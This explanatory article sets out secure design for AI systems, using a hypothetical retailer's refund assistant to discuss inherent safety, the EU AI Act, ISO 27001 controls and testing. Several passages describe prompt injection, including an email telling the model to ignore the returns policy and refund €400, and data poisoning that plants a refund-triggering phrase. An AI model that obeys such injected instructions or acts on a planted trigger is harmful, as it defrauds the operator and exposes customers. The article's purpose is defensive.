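# Secure system design and development as a way of reducing AI risk

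## What it means to reduce AI risk by design

In secure system design and development, developers reduce AI risk by choosing, before a system goes into use, what it contains, what it can access and what it can do, so that some harms become impossible and others stay small. By contrast, filters, monitors and similar safeguards are added around a system whose design still permits the harm. The design approach comes from older branches of engineering, especially the design of chemical plants and machinery, and from computer security research of the 1970s. European law now includes it in the rules for high-risk AI.

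People in the field disagree about what to prioritize. Some would extend ordinary security management under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information-security management systems. Some want standards written specifically for AI. Others would focus on removing hazards, on confining the model, or on training it to resist attack and adding layers of defence.

### A support assistant and its parts

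A hypothetical retailer wants to answer customers' emails faster. It buys a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on several years of support tickets. The resulting assistant reads each email, looks up the order, writes a reply, and issues a refund if the customer is owed money.

The data are the old tickets and whatever text the supplier used to train the original model. The training pipeline is the set of programs that clean the tickets, run the fine-tuning and store the resulting file of weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Serving software loads the weights, joins the retailer's instructions and the customer's email into one text, runs the model on it and passes the output on. The tools are order lookup and the refund service, two pieces of ordinary software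 through which the model can act. The assistant is therefore an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools.

Attackers can tamper with these parts or steal them. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. A dishonest contractor with access to the ticket archive might plant a few hundred fake conversations in which customers who use an odd phrase always get their money back. If the fine-tuned model learns the link, anyone who knows the phrase can use it to get a refund. Weight theft is copying the weights file without permission. The thief gets a working model without paying for it, may recover customers' details that the model memorised from the tickets, and can practise attacks on the copy in private.

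In prompt injection, an attacker with no inside access sends an email containing instructions, such as to ignore the returns policy and refund €400, and the model follows them. This can work because the model receives the retailer's instructions and the email as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words it should obey. Every email is therefore untrusted content, which is material an attacker could have written or altered. Some defences train the model to ignore such instructions, and others limit what it can do if it follows them.

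### One refund risk, treated both ways

Suppose a fraudster uses injected instructions to obtain refunds they aren't owed. The retailer could filter the model's output with a second program that inspects each proposed refund and blocks suspicious ones. This is an added mitigation. The assistant can still pay out any sum, so safety depends on how often the filter is right. If 1,000 fraudulent emails arrive in a day, each asking for €400, and the filter misses one in a hundred, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × €400, or €4,000. But that miss rate would come from tests on frauds the retailer already knew about, and a fraudster who finds a wording that the filter never catches could take the full €400,000.

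A design-stage measure changes what the assistant can do. The retailer can leave out the refund tool, so that the assistant only drafts a recommendation and a member of staff makes the payment. Then no email can make the assistant pay. Alternatively, the retailer can keep the tool and build hard limits of €50 per refund and €2,000 per day into the refund service. If the limits work correctly, the retailer can lose at most €2,000 a day through the tool, whatever the emails contain or the model outputs.

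Both versions have drawbacks. Customers who are owed more than €50 must wait for a person, and a fraudster who uses up the daily allowance by mid-morning leaves honest customers waiting too. With no refund tool, tired staff may approve bad recommendations out of habit. The retailer can also combine treatments, since a hard limit reduces the cost of a filter's mistakes. The risk that remains after the retailer has applied its chosen measures is called the residual risk, and the retailer has to decide whether to accept it.

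### Chemical plants and machinery

The preference for removing a hazard over guarding it is much older than AI. In 1974 a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, according to the US engineering society NSPE, which says the usual practice at the time was to control hazards through better procedures, more safety interlocks and better emergency response. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, used a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" to argue for removing hazards instead.

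Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* sets out the alternatives to adding protective equipment. A designer can use less of the hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less hazardous form, or eliminate the dangerous equipment or operation. Plants of the Flixborough type held large stocks of hot, flammable liquid because only a little of the raw material reacted on each pass and the rest had to be recycled. After the toxic leak at Bhopal in 1984, many companies drastically cut their stocks of the chemical involved, which had been convenient but not essential to store. Customers' card numbers in old support tickets are similarly hazardous to keep and not essential to store.

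The immediate cause of the Flixborough disaster was a badly engineered bypass, but Murphy and Ackroyd point out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material. The best argument for reducing risk by design is that it limits the damage from mistakes nobody foresaw. This also applies to software. For example, a daily refund limit caps the losses from fraud, whichever trick the fraudster finds.

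Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Dennis Hendershot explains why in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012): a change that reduces one hazard may increase another, and sometimes the hazardous property is also the useful one. Gasoline, for example, would be useless as a fuel if it could not burn. Removing an assistant's ability to pay refunds also makes it less useful, though not useless.

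Hendershot also sorts safety measures into inherent ones, which eliminate or greatly reduce the hazard; passive ones, which work without any device having to function; active ones, such as sprinklers; and procedural ones, such as staff rules. He treats the boundaries as blurred and does not much mind which category a good measure falls into. Leaving out the refund tool is plainly inherent, but the refund limit in code is harder to classify because it depends on a check that has to run every time. A more clearly inherent version would keep only €2,000 a day in the account the assistant pays from.

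ISO 12100, the international standard for safe machine design, turns the same preference into a fixed sequence. The designer starts with inherently safe design, then adds guards and other protective measures, and finally provides information for the user. For a press that could crush a hand, the designer first checks whether the gap can be made too narrow for a hand, then fits a guard, and then writes a warning label.

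### The order of measures in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies this sequence to AI. It requires providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them and put them on the market, to manage risk throughout each system's life. These systems include many that affect access to education, jobs and essential services, and some that law enforcement uses.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page, in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out three steps in paragraph 5. The provider must eliminate or reduce identified risks through adequate design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must apply mitigation and control measures to risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give the organisations that use the system the required information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall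 residual risk must both be acceptable.

The wording of Article 9 seems to rank its measures, with elimination first. Mitigation and control are for risks "that cannot be eliminated", and a provider cannot know which risks those are until it has tried to eliminate them. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineers' association VDE, holds instead that Article 9 sets no priority among measures and that the order comes from technical standards.

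These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### How far the duty to design out risk extends

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 set a stricter test, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable, citing evidence from medical devices, where the same words already applied.

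In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard for devices because it allowed manufacturers to weigh the cost of a further precaution against its benefit. The International Organization for Standardization, working with the Commission, then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop. Some consultants told their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document, so the strict rule encouraged firms to hide their reasoning from the people meant to check it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same with AI, where a provider can always add one more measure.

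They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which replaced "possible" with "technically feasible" and required residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act includes "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" from the residual risk requirement, as well as a proposed passage on weighing risk measures against the system's benefits.

So the criticism is only partly answered. Taken literally, "technically feasible" still goes too far, because a provider can always leave out the refund tool, or almost any other risky function, even if that means building nothing. Other parts of Article 9 prevent that result. Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Paragraph 2 ties the analysis to the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The sensible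 reading is that providers must design out any risk that isn't necessary for the system's purpose. Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may also consider the cost of doing so.

The duty probably would not apply to the retailer, because answering emails and paying refunds are not among the uses that make a system high-risk. Article 9 also does not protect the retailer's own money, since it deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A leak of customers' details would affect a fundamental right, but that alone would not make the assistant a high-risk system.

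### The draft standard prEN 18228

Providers can look for more detail in prEN 18228, a risk management standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing to support the Act. In February 2026, VDE described the standard's order of measures as a hierarchy of inherently safe design, protective measures, and user information and training. The draft released for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), includes a "Hierarchy of risk control" in clause 9.1, with a sub-clause on applying it. For a provider that follows the standard, it therefore matters much less in practice whether Article 9 itself ranks its measures.

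The draft covers security attacks because its definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm, includes cyber threats. It sets no levels of acceptable risk, and providers must set their own criteria. They must also take into account the "state of the art", which the draft ties to what is generally accepted as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino complained in 2023 that the phrase meant little more than this. A provider could satisfy the hierarchy while designing out risk only about as far as its competitors do.

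The text may still change. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is open for comment until 11 November 2026, and the catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* from the standards distributor iTeh gives a publication date of 30 March 2027. Compliance with the finished standard will create a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

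### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

A ranking of measures does little to help a software engineer find them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 computer security tutorial by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, is more useful for this. It explains how hardware and software can protect stored information from unauthorised use or modification. Its eight design principles are still in use, and the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* reduce most of them to a line each. The principles apply to the retailer's assistant as follows.

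- Economy of mechanism: keep the design as simple and small as possible, because faults in protective code do not show up in normal use. An engineer can read the few lines that enforce the refund limit, which nobody can do with a model's weights, so the limit belongs outside the model.
- Fail-safe defaults: base access on permission, so that anything nobody has expressly allowed stays forbidden. If the retailer installs a new tool for changing delivery addresses, the assistant cannot use it until someone grants access. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* offers a shop's emergency exit as an everyday case, since outsiders can never come in through it.
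- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority. The refund service checks the order and the limit each time, including for a second refund in the same conversation.
- Open design: do not let security depend on keeping the design secret. The limit should hold against a fraudster who has read the code and the assistant's instructions.
- Separation of privilege: require two parties to agree before anything dangerous happens. A refund above €50 needs both the assistant's proposal and a staff member's approval.
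- Least privilege: give each component only the access its task needs. Order lookup can open the orders of the customer who wrote the email and nobody else's.
- Least common mechanism: share as little as possible between users. If the assistant kept one set of notes for all customers, text planted by one could affect the reply to another, so it starts each conversation with none.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine. The approval screen shows the order, the sum and the reason together, because staff who have to hunt for them will start approving refunds unread.

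Saltzer and Schroeder also defined confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The purchased model is a borrowed program because the retailer did not write it, and it has to read customers' orders to be useful. It is harder to confine than ordinary software because a patient engineer can inspect a conventional program's instructions but cannot read a model's weights in the same way. A single email can also change what the model does. The principles therefore apply most directly to the software around the model, where the retailer can write a rule and test whether it holds.

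## The case for extending ISO 27001 to AI

Design principles only reduce risk if someone in the organisation is responsible for applying them and later checking that they still hold. Companies that manage their security under ISO/IEC 27001 already employ such people. One view is that an organisation should extend its existing security management to AI systems, because they are IT systems.

The OWASP AI Exchange states this view most clearly. It is an open project of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and publishes 383 pages of free guidance on AI security. The project's founder, Rob van der Veer, works on the ISO and European standards for AI security, according to its *Connect with us* page.

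The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* states that the project's position is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". According to its *AI Security Overview*, the project contributed 50 pages to the standards that support the EU AI Act and 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. These are the project's own figures, and page counts are a poor measure of influence. Still, people who helped write AI-specific guidance evidently see no conflict between that work and a single security system for the whole organisation.

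### The argument that AI systems are IT systems

According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, all the standards from ISO 27000 to 27005 apply to AI systems because "they are IT systems". It also states, "There is no need for an isolated secure development framework for AI."

An organisation should build on its existing security practices and add what is new, beginning with its list of assets to protect. An AI project adds training and test data, the model's weights, the training settings engineers choose, notes on experiments, the model's input and output text, and any data or models from outside. Once these are on the list, ordinary security measures can cover them. For example, engineers who handle sensitive training data get malware detection on their machines, and awareness training warns them not to leave experiment notes lying around.

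The Exchange also advises security managers to consider three routes of attack: interference during development, including through suppliers; inputs to the model; and conventional break-ins to the running system. For the retailer's support assistant, examples would be the contractor's fake tickets, the email containing refund instructions, and a break-in to copy the weights file.

A separate framework for AI could leave AI teams outside the code reviews, version control and security tests that the company's other developers already go through. Data scientists concentrate on getting a model to work, and the Exchange says that AI teams often neglect automated tests because they mistake the model's good performance for proof that the code is correct. Its source is a 2023 benchmark from Software Improvement Group, where van der Veer is chief AI officer. Data scientists also work with sensitive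 data, which conventional software engineers normally avoid. The Exchange recommends mixing data scientists and software engineers in the same teams.

Even if ISO 27001 is extended to AI, technical teams will depend on AI engineers for most AI-specific measures, because those measures require deep AI expertise.

### How ISO/IEC 27001 works

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to have a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to decide what to protect and how. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), applies to organisations of any type or size. The retailer's refund risk illustrates the main steps.

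The retailer first sets the scope, which is the parts of the business that the management system covers. It must consider where its work depends on other organisations, such as the supplier of its language model, and put the scope in writing. Anyone who relies on a certificate should read the written scope, because it may cover a company's payroll department but not its AI products.

Next, the retailer assesses its risks. It sets criteria for the risks it will accept, such as a maximum loss of €5,000 a day from any single kind of fraud. It then identifies how information within the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and names an owner for each risk. Refund fraud through prompt injection is a risk to integrity because it puts false refunds into the payment records. The retailer estimates the consequences and likelihood of each risk, compares the result with its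 criteria, and ranks the risks for treatment. On the figures used earlier, an assistant with no refund limit could lose €400,000 in a day, far more than the retailer's criterion allows.

In risk treatment, the retailer chooses how to deal with each risk and determines all the controls, or security measures, it needs. Organisations can design controls themselves "or identify them from any source". The extension view depends heavily on this permission, because it lets a company add a measure against prompt injection, from the Exchange's guidance or its own engineers, without waiting for a new edition of the standard. The retailer decides on hard limits in the refund service.

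The retailer then checks its controls against Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls, to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs. In a Statement of Applicability, it lists the necessary controls, explains why it included them, states whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any Annex A control. The risk's owner must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, here a possible loss of €2,000 a day.

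The retailer then runs internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the retailer's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether it works in practice. Top management must consider the findings. If the retailer wants a certificate, it also hires an outside certification body, which must itself meet another standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1.

The retailer has to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change. Connecting a language model to the refund service would surely count as one, so a company that follows the standard should assess the assistant before it starts receiving email.

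### Whether Annex A controls are mandatory

Guides for companies seeking certification sometimes mistakenly describe Annex A controls as compulsory. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.27 Secure Systems Architecture and Engineering Principles*, for instance, calls control 8.27 "a mandatory compliance control". The mistake is understandable because the annex is labelled "normative", which in ISO documents marks a binding part, and every control in it contains the word "shall".

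Annex A applies only through the clause on risk treatment, where a note describes it as "a list of possible information security controls". An organisation that claims conformity cannot leave out any requirement in clauses 4 to 10. Those clauses require it to compare its controls with Annex A and justify each exclusion, but not to adopt all 93 controls. For example, a company that writes no software can leave out secure coding if it explains why.

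A company that develops an AI system would struggle to justify leaving out control 8.27. High Table's advice is therefore sound for most people likely to follow it, even though the general claim is wrong.

### What control 8.27 requires

Control 8.27 covers secure system architecture and engineering principles. Its single-sentence requirement is that an organisation's principles for secure engineering "shall be established, documented, maintained and applied to any information system development activities", but it does not name any principles.

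The guidance on 8.27 in the companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, recommends designing security into every layer of a system's architecture, which High Table lists as the business, data, application, network and technology layers. Another commercial guide, ISMS.online's *Implementing ISO 27002 Control 8.27 for Stronger Security*, lists eight matters for the principles to cover. Some are specific, such as how to authenticate users, control sessions and validate data. Others require analysis of which measures a system needs against known threats, what those measures can prevent or detect, where they belong, and how they work together. All eight are guidance, although ISMS.online presents them as requirements. Only the one sentence in Annex A is binding on an organisation that has adopted the control.

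The guidance also names established architecture principles:

- security by design
- defence in depth, or several layers of protection
- failing securely
- distrusting input from external applications
- assuming breach
- least privilege
- least functionality
- usability and manageability

Several of these principles are familiar from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list. Least privilege has the same name there, failing securely is close to their fail-safe defaults, and usability is close to their psychological acceptability. Distrust of external input is the most obviously relevant to prompt injection.

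Under the security approach called zero trust, engineers assume breach, which means they design a system as if attackers had already entered the organisation's network. The system treats a request from inside the network as no more trustworthy than one from the open internet. It authenticates whoever makes the request, checks that they are authorised to make it, grants the least access needed, and encrypts the request from end to end.

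The guidance recommends reviewing the principles regularly to account for new threats and attack patterns. High Table's own steps for implementing the control include assessing how new technologies affect the existing architecture and updating the guidelines where necessary. A company that follows this advice when it adopts a language model would check whether principles written for conventional software are still good enough. Organisations should also review individual designs and, where a security measure falls short of its requirement, document the shortfall and acknowledge it openly.

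ISO/IEC 27002 explicitly allows an organisation to consider cost, time and complexity when it chooses its principles, as well as its own ability to build and maintain the technology. Legal scholars still disagree about whether Article 9 of the AI Act allows this kind of economic reasoning. The principles also apply to outside developers, and High Table advises companies to enforce them by contract.

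The same control was numbered 14.2.5 in the 2013 edition. According to ISMS.online, the older guidance did not explain what the principles should cover or how to choose them, and it did not mention zero trust or techniques such as security by design. The 2022 edition gives developers far more guidance, but the organisation still chooses which principles to use.

### The related development controls

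Six other controls in the same part of Annex A deal with development. High Table distinguishes 8.25, which covers the process, from 8.27, which covers the rules the resulting system must meet.

- 8.25, secure development life cycle: the organisation sets rules for developing software and systems securely, and applies them.
- 8.26, application security requirements: it identifies, specifies and approves security requirements whenever it develops or acquires an application.
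- 8.28, secure coding: it applies secure coding principles to software development, under a control that was new in 2022.
- 8.29, security testing in development and acceptance: it defines security tests and carries them out during the development life cycle.
- 8.30, outsourced development: it directs, monitors and reviews the work of outside developers.
- 8.31, separation of environments: it keeps development, testing and live operation apart, and secures each of them.

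The Exchange considers control 8.25 applicable to AI but points out that ISO/IEC 27002 covers it in only one page, although secure software development is a large and complex topic. The Exchange therefore refers readers to more detailed frameworks.

### Amendments and revisions since 2022

Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor ISO/IEC 27002 has changed since 2022 in a way that affects these controls. JIPDEC's *ISO/IEC 27000 ファミリー規格について* (2025), a status report from a Japanese information-technology institute, lists the current ISO/IEC 27002 as published in February 2022, with a corrected version in March, and the current ISO/IEC 27001 as published that October, with a matching Annex A.

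ISO/IEC 27001 has one amendment, titled "Climate action changes" (ISO, 2024). The full text, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Amendment No. 1 to IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2024), adds a sentence requiring organisations to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for them, and a note that interested parties can have requirements related to climate change. The amendment does not change Annex A.

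Work on a new edition of ISO/IEC 27002 has barely started. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC PWI 27002*, dates the proposal to 11 June 2026 and still lists the 2022 edition as the published one. In ISO27001security's *Generic infosec controls*, a member of the responsible committee reports unofficially that about 4 per cent of its roughly 800 experts answered a first call for comments on gaps in the standard. AI governance and security was among their most popular suggestions, along with quantum-resistant cryptography. Some also wanted the standard to refer to other documents on secure-by-design.

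The same committee member expects another discussion in March 2027 and then several years of drafting. Respondents doubted that such a large committee could keep up with the technology. In the meantime, companies have to supply their own AI-specific controls.

### Staff, audits and contracts already in place

The best argument for extending ISO 27001 to AI is that a certified company already has staff who assess risks, periodic audits, managers who must read the audit results, and contracts that let it make demands on suppliers. A separate AI programme would have to recreate much of this, and its instructions to engineers might conflict with those of the security programme.

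The supplier controls are a good example, because most companies buy their models. Under controls 5.19 to 5.22, a company manages the security risks of suppliers' products, agrees on security requirements with each supplier, manages risks from further up the supply chain, and reviews changes in the service. Suppose the retailer's supplier replaces the model behind the assistant with a newer one. If the retailer applies 5.22, it already has a process for evaluating the change and only needs to add suitable tests.

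This argument covers information security, not every harm an AI system can cause. The Exchange distinguishes risks to AI, such as attacks, from risks by AI, such as unfairness or threats to safety, and assigns the wider set of risks to a general AI programme. ISO/IEC 27001 assesses risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and an assistant that wrongly turns down honest customers may not compromise any of these.

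### Who chooses the principles

Critics can object that 8.27 demands very little. It requires an organisation to have principles and its developers to apply them, but the organisation decides what they are. High Table tells companies they can choose principles to suit their technology. It expects auditors to ask for the document that lists them and for a recent design in which developers took them into account. Advisera's *ISO 27001 control 8.27 Secure system architecture and engineering principles* says auditors look for principles that are part of the development process, and report a nonconformity if they find none. The retailer could pass both checks with principles about passwords, encryption and network segments, and still give its assistant an unlimited refund tool.

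Supporters of extension can reply that the risk assessment should determine the choice. Advisera itself advises companies to plan their architecture from the results of the risk assessment and their identified security requirements. ISO/IEC 27001 supports this reply because it requires an organisation to determine "all controls that are necessary" for the risk treatment it has chosen. If the retailer has listed prompt injection as an unacceptable risk and its design does nothing to limit the damage, an auditor has grounds to object, even if the retailer's written principles seem sensible.

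That is a good answer for risks that somebody has identified, but a weaker one for the rest. The comparison with Annex A will not reveal that a company has forgotten prompt injection or data poisoning, because none of the 93 controls mentions either. The Exchange notes that ISO/IEC 27005, the guide to managing information-security risks, does not mention AI-specific threats. Assessors have to know about such attacks already or consult a catalogue of them, such as the Exchange's.

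The Exchange also describes ISO/IEC 27001 as focused on controls, and newer laws such as the AI Act as more concerned with outcomes. It advises companies to extend their management systems with processes for showing that they have reduced risks sufficiently. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company itself defines "sufficiently" through its acceptance criteria. If the retailer raised its threshold from €5,000 to €400,000 a day and obtained the risk owner's signature, it might still conform to the standard without any refund limit.

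## Applying ISO 27001's architecture controls to a machine-learning system

Suppose the retailer keeps its limit of €5,000 a day for any one kind of fraud and asks a security architect to apply the standard seriously. The architect has to work out what each control means for the support assistant, and starts with an inventory of its assets.

### The asset inventory

A conventional inventory would contain the order database, the refund service, the source code and the passwords, and would probably list the assistant as one more application. The OWASP AI Exchange divides such an application into parts that an attacker can attack separately, including the text that software automatically adds to the model's input and the description of how the model is meant to behave. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2023 with agencies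 from the US and many other countries, adds logs, user feedback and assessments of a model's failures.

| Asset | If an attacker reads it | If an attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (old tickets) | Customers' personal details leak | The model learns a hidden trigger |
| Validation data (tickets for comparing versions during training) | Customers' personal details leak | Engineers pick the wrong version |
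| Test data (tickets held back for the final check) | The attacker knows the test in advance | A bad model passes |
| Weights | The attacker can practise on a private copy | A different model answers customers |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the number of passes over the tickets) | A competitor can copy the method | The model gets worse or memorises more |
| System prompt (the retailer's standing instructions) | The attacker knows the refund rules | Every customer gets new refund rules |
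| Retrieved documents (policy pages added to the input) | Internal policies leak | The assistant quotes a false policy |
| Experiment records | The attacker learns which tricks worked | Engineers cannot trace a fault |
| Logs | Customers' emails leak | Evidence of fraud disappears |

Retrieved documents are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary web pages. *Development-time threats*, part of the OWASP Exchange's guidance, argues that these documents control the model's behaviour just as training data does and need the same protection. For example, anyone at the retailer who can edit the returns policy page can change what the assistant promises.

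In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British government commissioned, Sotiropoulos gives the example of a small retailer backing up its chatbot's prompts, retrieved data and configuration so that it can restore a known good state. The backed-up versions have to match. If an engineer restores last month's weights but leaves this month's prompt in place, nobody has tested that combination. Automatic inventory tools don't solve this problem, because the usual software lists cover libraries but not models or datasets.

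### Trust boundaries

The architect next follows each piece of text from where it enters to where it can do harm. A customer's email crosses the first trust boundary when it reaches the serving software, which joins it to the system prompt and the retrieved documents. There is no further boundary between the retailer's instructions and the customer's words, where a conventional architect would look for one, because the model receives everything as a single run of text. The fraudster could therefore control anything the model outputs.

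The next boundary, between the model and its tools, matters most because ordinary code on the tools' side can check every request. The reply crosses another boundary to reach the customer, and could expose a different customer's details.

Development has three boundaries of its own. The supplier's weights come in from outside. Tickets pass from the archive into training, and they are untrusted even before any contractor handles them because customers wrote them. New weights, prompts and documents pass from development into live use.

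### Control 8.25: what counts as development

The rules for secure development under 8.25 normally govern code. The assistant's behaviour also depends on its weights, prompt and documents, so the architect extends the rules to these as well. ISO/IEC 27002 supports this reading, because it says that development can take place inside office applications, browsers and databases. Rewriting the system prompt in a browser window is therefore software development, even when a support manager does it.

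So nobody edits the live assistant directly. For chatbots, Sotiropoulos would let only data scientists change prompts and retrieved data, and only through an automated release pipeline. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy such changes. This is awkward for a retailer with one data scientist, because one of its software engineers will have to learn enough about prompts to review them.

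### Control 8.26: requirements that a test can settle

The refund limit has a precedent in ISO/IEC 27002, which lists "approval limits or dual approvals" among possible application requirements. The same list includes a warning about free-text fields, where confidential data can build up without anyone planning to store it. Support tickets carry this risk because they are free text and some customers type their card numbers into them.

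Whether anyone can verify a requirement on a machine-learning system depends on how it is worded. "The assistant shall not obey instructions in emails" applies to the model, and no test can show that it always holds. A tester can check "The refund service shall pay no more than €2,000 a day, whatever requests it receives" in an afternoon, because it applies to ordinary code. The architect therefore writes as many requirements as possible on ordinary code, such as that order lookup returns one customer's orders and that the refund service pays each order once. The rest become measured targets, such as agreeing with experienced staff on 97 per cent of test tickets.

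### Control 8.27: distrusting the model

The architect applies the principle of distrusting external input to the retailer's own model as well, and puts a check between the model and each tool. A fuller version of this check is a policy engine, which is ordinary software that uses fixed rules to permit or refuse each action.

ISO/IEC 27002 also describes running applications in isolated virtual instances, so that an attacker who takes over one instance cannot affect the others. The assistant can run in a new instance for each conversation, which has access only to that customer's orders and is destroyed afterwards. A fraudster who takes complete control of the model can then reach only his own orders, and only until the conversation ends. The drawback is that the assistant has no record of a customer's earlier complaints unless the order system has stored them.

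### Control 8.28: code around the model

Secure coding principles can govern the code that checks a model's output, but not the model's weights, which nobody writes line by line. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends checking that the output of a complex algorithm lies within safe bounds before a safety-critical or financial application uses it. It adds that the checking code is simple and therefore much easier to prove correct. The refund limit applies this advice to a language model's output.

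Coding principles also apply to the scripts that prepare training data, where mistakes are easy to miss. The OWASP AI Exchange mentions a typical one, in which a programmer creates a new table of data in Python but doesn't assign it to anything. Suppose a line in the retailer's script removes card numbers from the tickets. Such a line often produces a cleaned copy and leaves the original unchanged. If the programmer forgets to assign the copy, the model trains on the card numbers, no error message appears, and the model still works well.

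Automated tests would catch this mistake. According to the Exchange, such tests cover an industry average of 43 per cent of code, while a common recommendation is 80 per cent. The retailer should start by testing the script that removes personal data.

### Control 8.29: acceptance testing without a complete specification

Acceptance testing is one of the two places where the controls fit machine learning badly. ISO/IEC 27002 calls for a test plan with inputs and expected outputs, followed by independent testing to ensure that the system works "as expected and only as expected". The refund service can pass such a test, and a handful of cases covers its whole rule. A tester requests €50 and expects a payment, requests €50.01 and expects a refusal, then makes more valid requests until the daily total reaches €2,000 and the next request fails.

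The model has no such rule. The retailer can describe the behaviour it wants, such as offering a refund when goods arrive damaged, but it can't list the right reply to every possible email. A tester who sees a good reply to one email learns little about how the model would reply to the same email with a sentence added. "Only as expected" is the harder half of the phrase because it covers everything the assistant should never do.

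Random sampling gives the retailer only a weak upper limit on the assistant's error rate. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 randomly chosen test emails without a serious error. If its true error rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. At 1,000 emails a day, that still allows up to one serious error a day on average. To lower the limit to one a year with the same confidence, the retailer would need about 1.1 million tests without a serious error.

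Even that calculation assumes that live emails resemble the test emails, but a fraudster looks for wording that nobody tested. If a contractor has planted an odd phrase that triggers refunds, a test set without that phrase will not reveal it, no matter how large the set is.

The architect therefore splits the test in two. In the first part, which has a complete specification, the tester replaces the model with a small program that makes the worst requests it can: €400 for every email, other customers' orders, the same refund twice. If the limits hold against this program, they hold against any model, including a poisoned one.

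The second part measures the model itself, and the retailer accepts the result as a rate, not a guarantee. The test set contains held-back tickets and known injection emails, and someone writes down the pass marks before the run. The tester uses the same weights, prompt, documents and settings as the live system. If a second model grades the replies, the retailer has to check the grader as well. ISO/IEC 27002 lets the organisation decide how many layers of such "meta-testing" are useful. Having an employee regrade 200 replies seems a sensible minimum.

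Each significant change requires repeating all the tests. NCSC recommends treating major updates like new versions, because a change to the data, model or prompt can change the system's behaviour. An engineer who corrects one sentence in the prompt cannot tell from reading it what else the system will do differently. After the tests, the retailer can release the change to a small group of customers first, which ISO/IEC 27002 allows, and have staff approve every reply for the first two weeks.

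None of this makes the model work "only as expected", though it probably satisfies the control, which requires testing but sets no pass mark. The model's remaining error rate is recorded under the requirements that the design doesn't fully meet.

### Control 8.30: contractors and training data

A contractor who cleans the old tickets falls under control 8.30. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests giving outside developers the threat model and asking for evidence that they have tested for malicious content, whether intentional or not. A reviewer can read every line of a short program but can't closely read 200,000 tickets, and a few hundred fake conversations would look like all the others.

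The retailer can avoid the problem by having the contractor deliver a cleaning script instead of cleaned tickets. The contractor develops the script on invented tickets, and the retailer's engineers read it and run it themselves. A second script can also compare every ticket that ends in a refund with the payment records to catch fake conversations, which have no matching payment.

### Controls 8.31 and 8.33: live data in the training environment

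Control 8.33 protects the information that testers use, and it belongs with control 8.31, which separates the development, test and production environments. In conventional software, the sensitive data is in production. Developers work with invented customer data, so a careless colleague or a malicious library can't leak real records from the development environment.

Fine-tuning reverses the usual arrangement because the model has to learn from real tickets. The archive moves to where the engineers work, while the live system may not need it at all. OWASP therefore rates control 8.31, which separates development, test and production environments, as only partly covering the problem. The British code of practice that Sotiropoulos explains allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments.

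ISO/IEC 27002 is not entirely consistent on whether an organisation may copy live data into development. Its guidance on control 8.33 advises against copying sensitive information there, but lists precautions for organisations that do. Its guidance on 8.31 allows copying if the development systems have equivalent controls. The architect can rely on that exception, but then every laptop, shared drive and rented processor that handles the tickets must have the same protections as the order database.

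It is more practical to stop treating development as a single environment. OWASP suggests separate areas for application development, data engineering and training, each with its own access rules. The retailer could arrange them like this:

1. Application developers, who write the prompts, tools and serving software, work only with synthetic tickets.
2. Two data engineers can open the archive in a data-preparation area. Their script replaces names, addresses, card numbers and order numbers with placeholders.
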